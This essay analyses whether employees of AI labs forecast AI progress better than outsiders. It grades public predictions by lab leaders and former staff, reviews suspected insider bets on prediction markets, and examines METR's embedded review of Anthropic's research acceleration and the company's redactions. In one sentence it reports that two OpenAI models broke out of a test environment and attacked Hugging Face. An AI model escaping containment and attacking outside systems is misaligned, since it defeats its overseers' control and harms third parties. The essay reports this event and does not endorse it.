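The institute could compare its 20 employees of leading AI companies with the 56 other people in its industry group. A standard calculation shows how large a difference such a comparison could find. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest detectable gap is about

2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/56) ≈ 0.73 standard deviations

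That is four times the largest gap between groups in the 2022 tournament. The institute would need roughly 480 people in each group to detect a gap of 0.18 standard deviations, and it would struggle to find that many lab employees willing and allowed to take part. A modest benefit from access could therefore go undetected in LEAP for years.

Recruiting more people would not address the possibility that insiders may simply be more optimistic. The questions would also have to include some that reward caution, such as whether a lab will miss a deadline or customers will adopt a product slowly.

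Comparing lab employees' forecasts about their own company with their forecasts about a rival would need fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic employees could each forecast both companies' revenue, release dates and next test scores. Suppose OpenAI's staff missed OpenAI's revenue by 10% on average and Anthropic's by 25%, while Anthropic's staff showed the opposite pattern. Neither general forecasting skill nor optimism about AI as a whole could explain both results. Employees might do better partly because they follow public news about their employer more closely, so outsiders who specialise in each company should answer the same questions.

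This design would mainly test access to facts about a single company. It would not work for forecasts of the date of AGI or the chance of a catastrophe, because those outcomes aren't specific to one lab.

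## The public record of forecasts by lab leaders, staff and former staff

Lab leaders rarely answer the same questions as a panel of outsiders, but they make dated predictions in interviews and essays that anyone can check once the date has passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three of the predictions below in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and Fortune (2026) reported a fourth. The predictions by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, come from VentureBeat (2025) and Fortune (2025). Jessica Taylor collected those by Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in *2025 in AI predictions*.

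| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
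| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | True of some engineers by January 2026 |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Not met |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" become "very plausible" in "another couple of years" | About September 2027 | Arguably met a year early |
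| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields within two to four years | March 2029 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis" in "3-5 years" | 2030 | Open |

The three predictions for 2025 were all wrong. Musk's newer prediction still has a few weeks to come true, but he defined superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

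Hassabis set a more precise test than most. He wanted AI to invent important conjectures, "not just prove existing ones", so the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't pass. Amodei, unusually, gave a probability. He was 70% or 80% confident in the Nobel-level forecast, and said people might laugh at him for ten years if he was wrong.

### How much code AI was writing

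Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the most generous reading, that he meant code at Anthropic, a little over seven months after he spoke. On a minority of teams, AI was writing about 90% of the merged code, meaning code engineers had accepted into a shared codebase. Across the whole company, the share was probably closer to half. It was higher if one also counted scripts that people ran once and threw away.

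Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Another Anthropic employee gave the 90% figure at a conference. Both were describing the present at their own company, which shows that insiders can describe even current facts loosely. Outsiders who treat such remarks as data will repeat the error. Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's official documents much more than Amodei's off-the-cuff ones. Its own estimate drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so some access was useful even for checking whether the prediction had come true.

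Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score for the six-month deadline is 0.65² = 0.42, where lower is better. Someone who gave the prediction a 30% chance would have scored 0.09. The Redwood Research author, who doesn't work at Anthropic, had expected the prediction to fail and thought nine to 15 months was more realistic.

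By January 2026, ten months after the prediction, AI was writing more than 90% of some engineers' code. Fortune reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic said Claude had written all 49 code changes he submitted over two days, and that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote, "I don't write code anymore". These are two individuals who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average engineer. Still, Amodei predicted the direction correctly and missed the timing by months, a smaller error than a sceptic would have made by expecting AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

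The forecast was also easier to fulfil than it sounded. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader who took "90 percent of the code" to mean 90 percent of the work would have overestimated the change even if the date had been right.

### Agents came late and discoveries came early

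OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* treats this and Altman's prediction as failures. Assistants of that kind did struggle to attract users, but agents that write software did much better. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Altman was roughly right about programming, though a little early, and too optimistic about most other office work.

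By contrast, OpenAI underestimated how quickly AI would advance in science. In a 2025 statement on Taylor's list, the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" about more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 AI apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Altman had forecast in September 2025 that AI would make discoveries beyond unaided humans in a couple of years, which was bolder than his company's forecast but still too slow.

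OpenAI's staff had better evidence than almost anyone about how quickly their models were improving at mathematics, yet the company's public forecast was at least a year too late. The forecast may have been deliberately modest, but if it was sincere, access didn't prevent a large error about OpenAI's own technology.

### Why two scorecards disagree

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. Those who had overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

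The record looks much worse for lab leaders in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Its September 4 issue listed 11 predictions and graded five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about agents, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and one by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The hit was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, who had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

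Both verdicts can be right because they are based on different measures. Suppose ten milestones will arrive 7 to 17 months from now, with an average of 12 months.

| Forecast for all ten milestones | Hits by the deadline | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from now | 0 of 10 | 6 months too early |
| Five years from now | 10 of 10 | 4 years too late |

The first forecaster scores zero and the second gets full marks if forecasts are judged by counting hits, but the first does much better if they are judged by how far off they were in time. Anyone planning for the next year would also have been better off listening to the first forecaster, whose errors here fit Todd's rule almost exactly.

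The two measures can rate the same forecast very differently. According to Taylor, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance in 2024 that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36. But it was only about nine months early, while the median forecast for such a result among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 28 years too late.

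#### Which predictions get counted

The Ledger records "the loudest public predictions about AI". Predictions usually attract attention because they are extreme, and extreme predictions fail more often. A lab leader's accurate remark that revenue will double attracts little attention. Taylor warns of a similar bias in another list of predictions, because people who make notable near-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive progress. Nine of that list's 12 graded predictions about 2025 expected too much of AI.

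Deadlines add to the problem because the first predictions to be judged are mostly those with the shortest deadlines, which tend to be the boldest. The Ledger's six open predictions have later deadlines. It rated one open prediction as on track in its August issue and three by September, so the proportion of hits could rise considerably as those deadlines arrive.

Five verdicts are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, one correct forecast in five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

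#### What counts as coming true

Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" and that hospitals should stop training new ones. The Ledger tested whether AI had displaced radiologists by 2021, and graded the prediction as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This is a fair test of his advice about training, but it provides little evidence on whether the software reads scans more accurately than people do, which was his literal prediction.

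Altman's forecast about agents is hard to grade for a different reason. He said we "may" see them, which could mean a 30% chance or an 80% one, and no outcome can refute it. The Ledger graded "may" as though it meant "will". Todd's method is more lenient, because a range of six to 18 months covers both a perfect forecast and one that took three times as long as predicted to come true. Amodei's forecast about code falls near the slow end of that range. If his best guess was four and a half months and the true figure was nine to 15, it took from two to more than three times as long as he expected.

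Some claims can't be graded because they don't imply anything that a critic could check a year later. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported that Musk agreed.

Amodei has rated his own forecasts more favorably than the Ledger did. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". A margin of a year or two is wide relative to his main forecast, made in 2025, which was for two to four years ahead.

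### Former staff and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers, which its authors later used to compare actual progress with the predicted pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of that pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

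At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that AI 2027 placed six months ahead takes about nine months (6 / 0.65). At 75% it takes eight. AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but its error was well within the range that Todd found for company leaders. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario also described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they expected actual progress to lag behind it.

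The 65% figure depends on the method used. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, though they consider that less informative. The original graph projecting the length of tasks AI could complete also contained an error. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

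#### Old access or public trends

If Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI had given him a lasting advantage, AI 2027 should have done better than outsiders on questions where OpenAI had private data. The comparison with Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasting survey is mixed:

- **Coding benchmark.** AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. The survey's volunteers also expected too much on this benchmark.
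- **Revenue in 2025.** AI 2027 predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. The volunteers underestimated the leading labs' combined revenue by about half.
- **Revenue in 2026.** AI 2027 expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

The scenario's advantage on revenue looks less like a result of inside knowledge once the 2026 figure is included. By then Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for two years, and he had never worked at the company that broke the trend. An outdated starting figure had also made the volunteers' forecast less accurate.

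AI 2027 has to guess the size of the labs' largest training runs, which a current employee would know. It estimates that no leading lab had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but describes its uncertainty as extremely wide because labs no longer disclose such figures.

Kokotajlo and colleagues based their later updates mainly on public evidence. In April 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's published measurements of the tasks that AI could complete, the performance of newly released models, and sales of coding agents. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, they added to this evidence a published survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made their coding about four times faster. Lifland and colleagues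 thought that employees were probably exaggerating, and Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup.

The authors still hear things that the public doesn't. They used another researcher's private estimate, and they mention conversations with lab staff who expect AI to automate AI research even sooner than the authors do. They give these claims little weight because many other researchers disagree. But they point out that if nobody at the labs expected this automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't happen by then. On this view, the fact that some insiders do expect it is weak evidence that fast progress is possible.

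The three authors' forecasts differed even though they shared evidence. In August 2026, their medians for the same milestone were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, the former insider, gave the earliest date, but one case can't show whether working at OpenAI caused that. He may have joined because he already took fast progress seriously.

Other people who left OpenAI in 2024 have reached very different conclusions. In forecasts from 2025 on Taylor's list, Miles Brundage expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, Andrej Karpathy said AGI felt about a decade away, and Ilya Sutskever said it would take five to twenty years for AI to learn as well as a person does. They were describing somewhat different things, but if knowing OpenAI's secrets in early 2024 had been almost enough to predict when such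 systems would arrive, the forecasts of people who had worked there should have been closer together.

Brundage also made one of the few near-term predictions about harm. In 2025 he said it seemed that AI would become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor graded this as likely false because nothing suggested that it had happened. But it is hard to show that the prediction was false, because Brundage predicted a capability, and a model can be capable of causing a disaster that never occurs.

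### Labs that disagree about their own speed-up

Insiders disagree about the present as well as the future. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

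A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on November 29 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Something may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been describing useful help too small to show up in the index. Read separately, the two statements would lead to very different forecasts.

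In its November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had announced that, by its own assessment, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It said it was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

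These reports conflict less than they appear to, because AI can complete more tasks without speeding up research very much. Suppose, using an invented figure, that such tasks take up 30% of a researcher's time and that AI instantly completes the ones it succeeds at. At a 23% success rate, the researcher saves about 7% of their time and works 1.07 times as fast. At 46%, they save about 14% and work 1.16 times as fast. Doubling AI's success rate therefore makes research only about 8% faster, and even less if experiments are mostly waiting for chips. A lab would need to know the real share of time these tasks take before it could use its own task statistics to predict how fast progress will be next year.

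#### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Lab leaders have reasons to overstate progress, because rapid progress attracts investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that AI was moving fast and that his earlier prediction had come true. It was more troubled by his failure to correct the record than by the forecast itself. Anthropic also has a reason to be careful, since part of its plan for avoiding catastrophe depends on people trusting what it says about AI's abilities.

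Labs also have reasons to understate progress. A lab that says AI isn't yet building itself may hope to reassure regulators, and one that predicts only small discoveries is less likely to embarrass itself by falling short. Labs also benefit from keeping promising results from rivals. Jacob Coxon's account of executives' private fears suggests that they play down risk in public too.

The errors go in both directions, which is hard to explain by hype alone. Lab leaders were too optimistic about agents and programming, and OpenAI was too pessimistic about mathematics. Lengthening the timelines in every lab forecast would have improved the forecasts for agents and programming but worsened the one for mathematics.

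### Employees betting on release dates

Prediction markets offer a more direct test, because traders with inside information can profit from it only when the price doesn't already reflect what they know. In 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on such markets. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's policies forbid this (Wired's report appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so the case doesn't show how accurate the bets were.

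The data company Unusual Whales looked for similar trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where trades are public but traders use pseudonyms. It flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, going back to March 2023, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts appeared and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, according to Gizmodo. In December 2025, The Information reported that four accounts had together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

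Nobody has proved that OpenAI employees owned these accounts. Outsiders could have noticed test pages or heard rumours. Unusual Whales also selected accounts partly because they looked like insiders', so its list can't show how often insiders lose. But it is hard to explain a group of new accounts making large bets hours before an announcement as general skill at forecasting AI.

The best-documented case comes from Google and concerns search rankings, not AI models. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using an internal tool to see the company's 2025 list of popular searches before publication. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million in profit (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Investigators say he made more than 20 trades with near-perfect accuracy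 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, 2026). These are allegations, and in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

If the allegations are right, a rough calculation gives the size of the advantage. A winning contract pays $1, so if every bet had won, turning $2.75 million into about $3.95 million would mean an average price of 70 cents, weighted by the money at stake. Other traders therefore considered these outcomes about 70% likely, while the internal tool allegedly made them almost certain. The true gap was probably larger, because heavy buying pushes the price up.

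All of the suspected trades concern dates or results that a company had already decided or measured. This fits the evidence from stock analysts, and knowing these before the public does is about as strong an advantage as access can provide. If such trading were allowed, outsiders could also benefit by inferring the insiders' information from the price. Polymarket's chief executive at first welcomed informed traders for a similar reason, but US authorities now treat such trading as illegal. No comparable evidence exists for questions like the date of AGI, where a trader would have to wait years to be paid.

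### Would any optimist have done as well?

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison during a period when AI advanced quickly, so optimism may explain part of their lead, as it may for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Suppose that a leader always predicts a milestone will take six months, an optimist without access predicts 12, and a cautious outsider predicts 36. If milestones take 12 months, the leader is off by six months, the optimist by none and the cautious outsider by 24. If they take 48 months, the leader is off by 42 months, the optimist by 36 and the cautious outsider by 12. The leader's lead over the cautious outsider in the first case is not evidence that access improves forecasts, because the optimist did even better without it.

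Todd's record suggests that public information could have produced much of the leaders' accuracy. Todd's early forecasts were above average for the panel but still too slow, which Todd traces to two mistakes: placing forecasts halfway between AI's older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and thinking of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Correcting these mistakes didn't require inside information, and Todd, who had corrected both by the end of 2025, reports more accurate forecasts since then.

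But optimism alone did not make forecasts accurate. Taylor's list includes enthusiasts who predicted that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, or that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Musk and Amodei also appear among the misses, and nothing in the list distinguishes people who run labs from people who only follow them. Accurate forecasters had to know how optimistic to be about each task, and insiders should have an advantage there.

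AI's breakthrough in mathematics is a good place to look for an advantage from insider access, because public trends misled almost everyone. Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few who saw it coming. In July 2025, Schmidt, who had stopped running Google long before, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was closer than the one OpenAI published that year, though he is well connected and may have heard something from the labs. It could also have been luck, since it was one success among many bold predictions.

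The strongest case that access gives long-range insight is an older one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI measured how models improved with more data and computing power, when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000. They forecast that the trend would hold at costs of up to $10 billion, and that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Models went on to do both. Outsiders without those measurements had much less reason to expect this, so access may have given the group an advantage for a time in forecasting years ahead. This is Amodei's recollection, not a scored forecast, and he says many people inside OpenAI didn't believe the prediction either.

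## Outside evaluators given employee-like access to a lab

Evaluators from METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic let them examine its measurements, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check the ones Amodei remembers from 2019.

The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Besides the benchmark scores, staffing figures and interviews described earlier, Anthropic shared metrics from the main stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it mostly used to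 analyse the data.

METR had less access than an employee gets. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. But METR had far more access than evaluators usually get. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it had ten business days of access to the model, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In the longer project, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

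Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this by then. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

Most of the team thought that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a computer program or a language model can grade. A factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

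The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
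| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can also move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

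METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Or its earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. For example, Anthropic might have appeared to gain 10 points a year in the earlier period but really gained 14. If it then gained 19 points in the past year, its pace would seem to have risen by a factor of 1.9 when the true factor was about 1.4.

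METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff had seen early signs of such contributions.

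### What outsiders could have worked out

A careful reader of public documents could have got close to the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that system cards, which labs publish about new models, already contained estimates of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, a small change compared with the uncertainty.

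Other public evidence suggested an acceleration but was harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

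Revenue was growing faster too. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But combined revenue can grow faster even if no company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd found a similar pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

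Access was more useful for judging whether the acceleration would last. Public data showed a large jump when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether an unusually large amount of computing power caused the jump, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. It found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

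A single jump in progress can look like a faster trend. If a lab makes eight months' worth of its usual progress in two months and otherwise keeps to its old pace, it makes 18 months of progress that year and 12 the next. A forecaster who extended the first year's pace would expect 50% too much progress in the second.

METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models newer than Mythos, and knew when most employees had started using them. This information made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. METR's data on training compute also addressed the question the public analysis had left open.

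Anthropic had already published some facts about unreleased models. In its August risk report, the company described an internal model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress, but had improved much more on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had not given the model many general skills because it was only for internal use. If so, the index may understate progress in the skills that matter most for speeding up AI research.

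The 80% figure depended most on access. METR's reasons for it are among the parts that Anthropic removed, according to Cotra.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and of forecasts. METR published a table listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot with four companies earlier that year, by contrast, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

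Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought the details had commercial value and that rivals could learn from them. The concern is reasonable, because a method that makes training more efficient is valuable to a rival, and in September Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. But readers can't tell which redactions were necessary for this purpose, and METR did not endorse the reasoning.

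METR could see the redacted evidence and publish its highest-level conclusions, but the redactions stopped other people from finding mistakes. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another forecaster who read the same material might have put the AI share of the acceleration at 50% instead of 80%.

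METR also found no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration. Forecasters need to know whether progress will stall for lack of chips, data or good ideas, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic. Its main finding is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

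### The August statement in public and in private

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for further improvement to show.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

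The public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader told only that the figure was between one and two might reasonably have guessed 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

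The difference mattered because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the evidence showed it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

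In this case, access clearly corrected a forecaster's understanding of the present. Someone who relied on the August statement would have started from too low a figure, and could not have learned from the public version how close the private estimate was to two.

### Staff reports of their own speed

Employees' impressions are the easiest inside evidence to collect, but they are among the least reliable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed part of the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

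METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but it thought the evidence Anthropic had presented did not establish this. Anthropic used the survey to argue that AI was not yet very powerful, and employees' answers are just as weak as evidence when they suggest that it is.

METR had reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, it ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

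The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown result is out of date. The gap between what developers perceived and what METR measured is still a reason for caution, but METR has struggled to repeat the measurement. In August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools, and by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

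The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose half of all developers would save 50% of their time with AI and the other half would save 10%, for an average of 30%. If everyone in the first group refuses to work without AI, the experiment will measure a saving of only 10%. So self-reports may be too high and the best available experiment's estimate too low, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between them.

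By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting far larger gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the company's fourfold productivity figure, if taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

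In October, staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls and estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster work by staff also does not necessarily make Anthropic's models improve faster by the same factor, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips.

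#### Can a twelvefold speed-up be right?

Cotra argues that a figure near 12 is consistent with METR's estimate. AI progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods start improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If each source previously contributed half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

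Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, improving methods three times as fast would take 3² = 9 times as much research work. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

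The result depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting figure. If overall progress speeds up by a factor of x, methods improve 2x − 1 times as fast and the extra work needed is (2x − 1)². The table applies these formulas to METR's estimates. It assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and does not yet allow for harder ideas.

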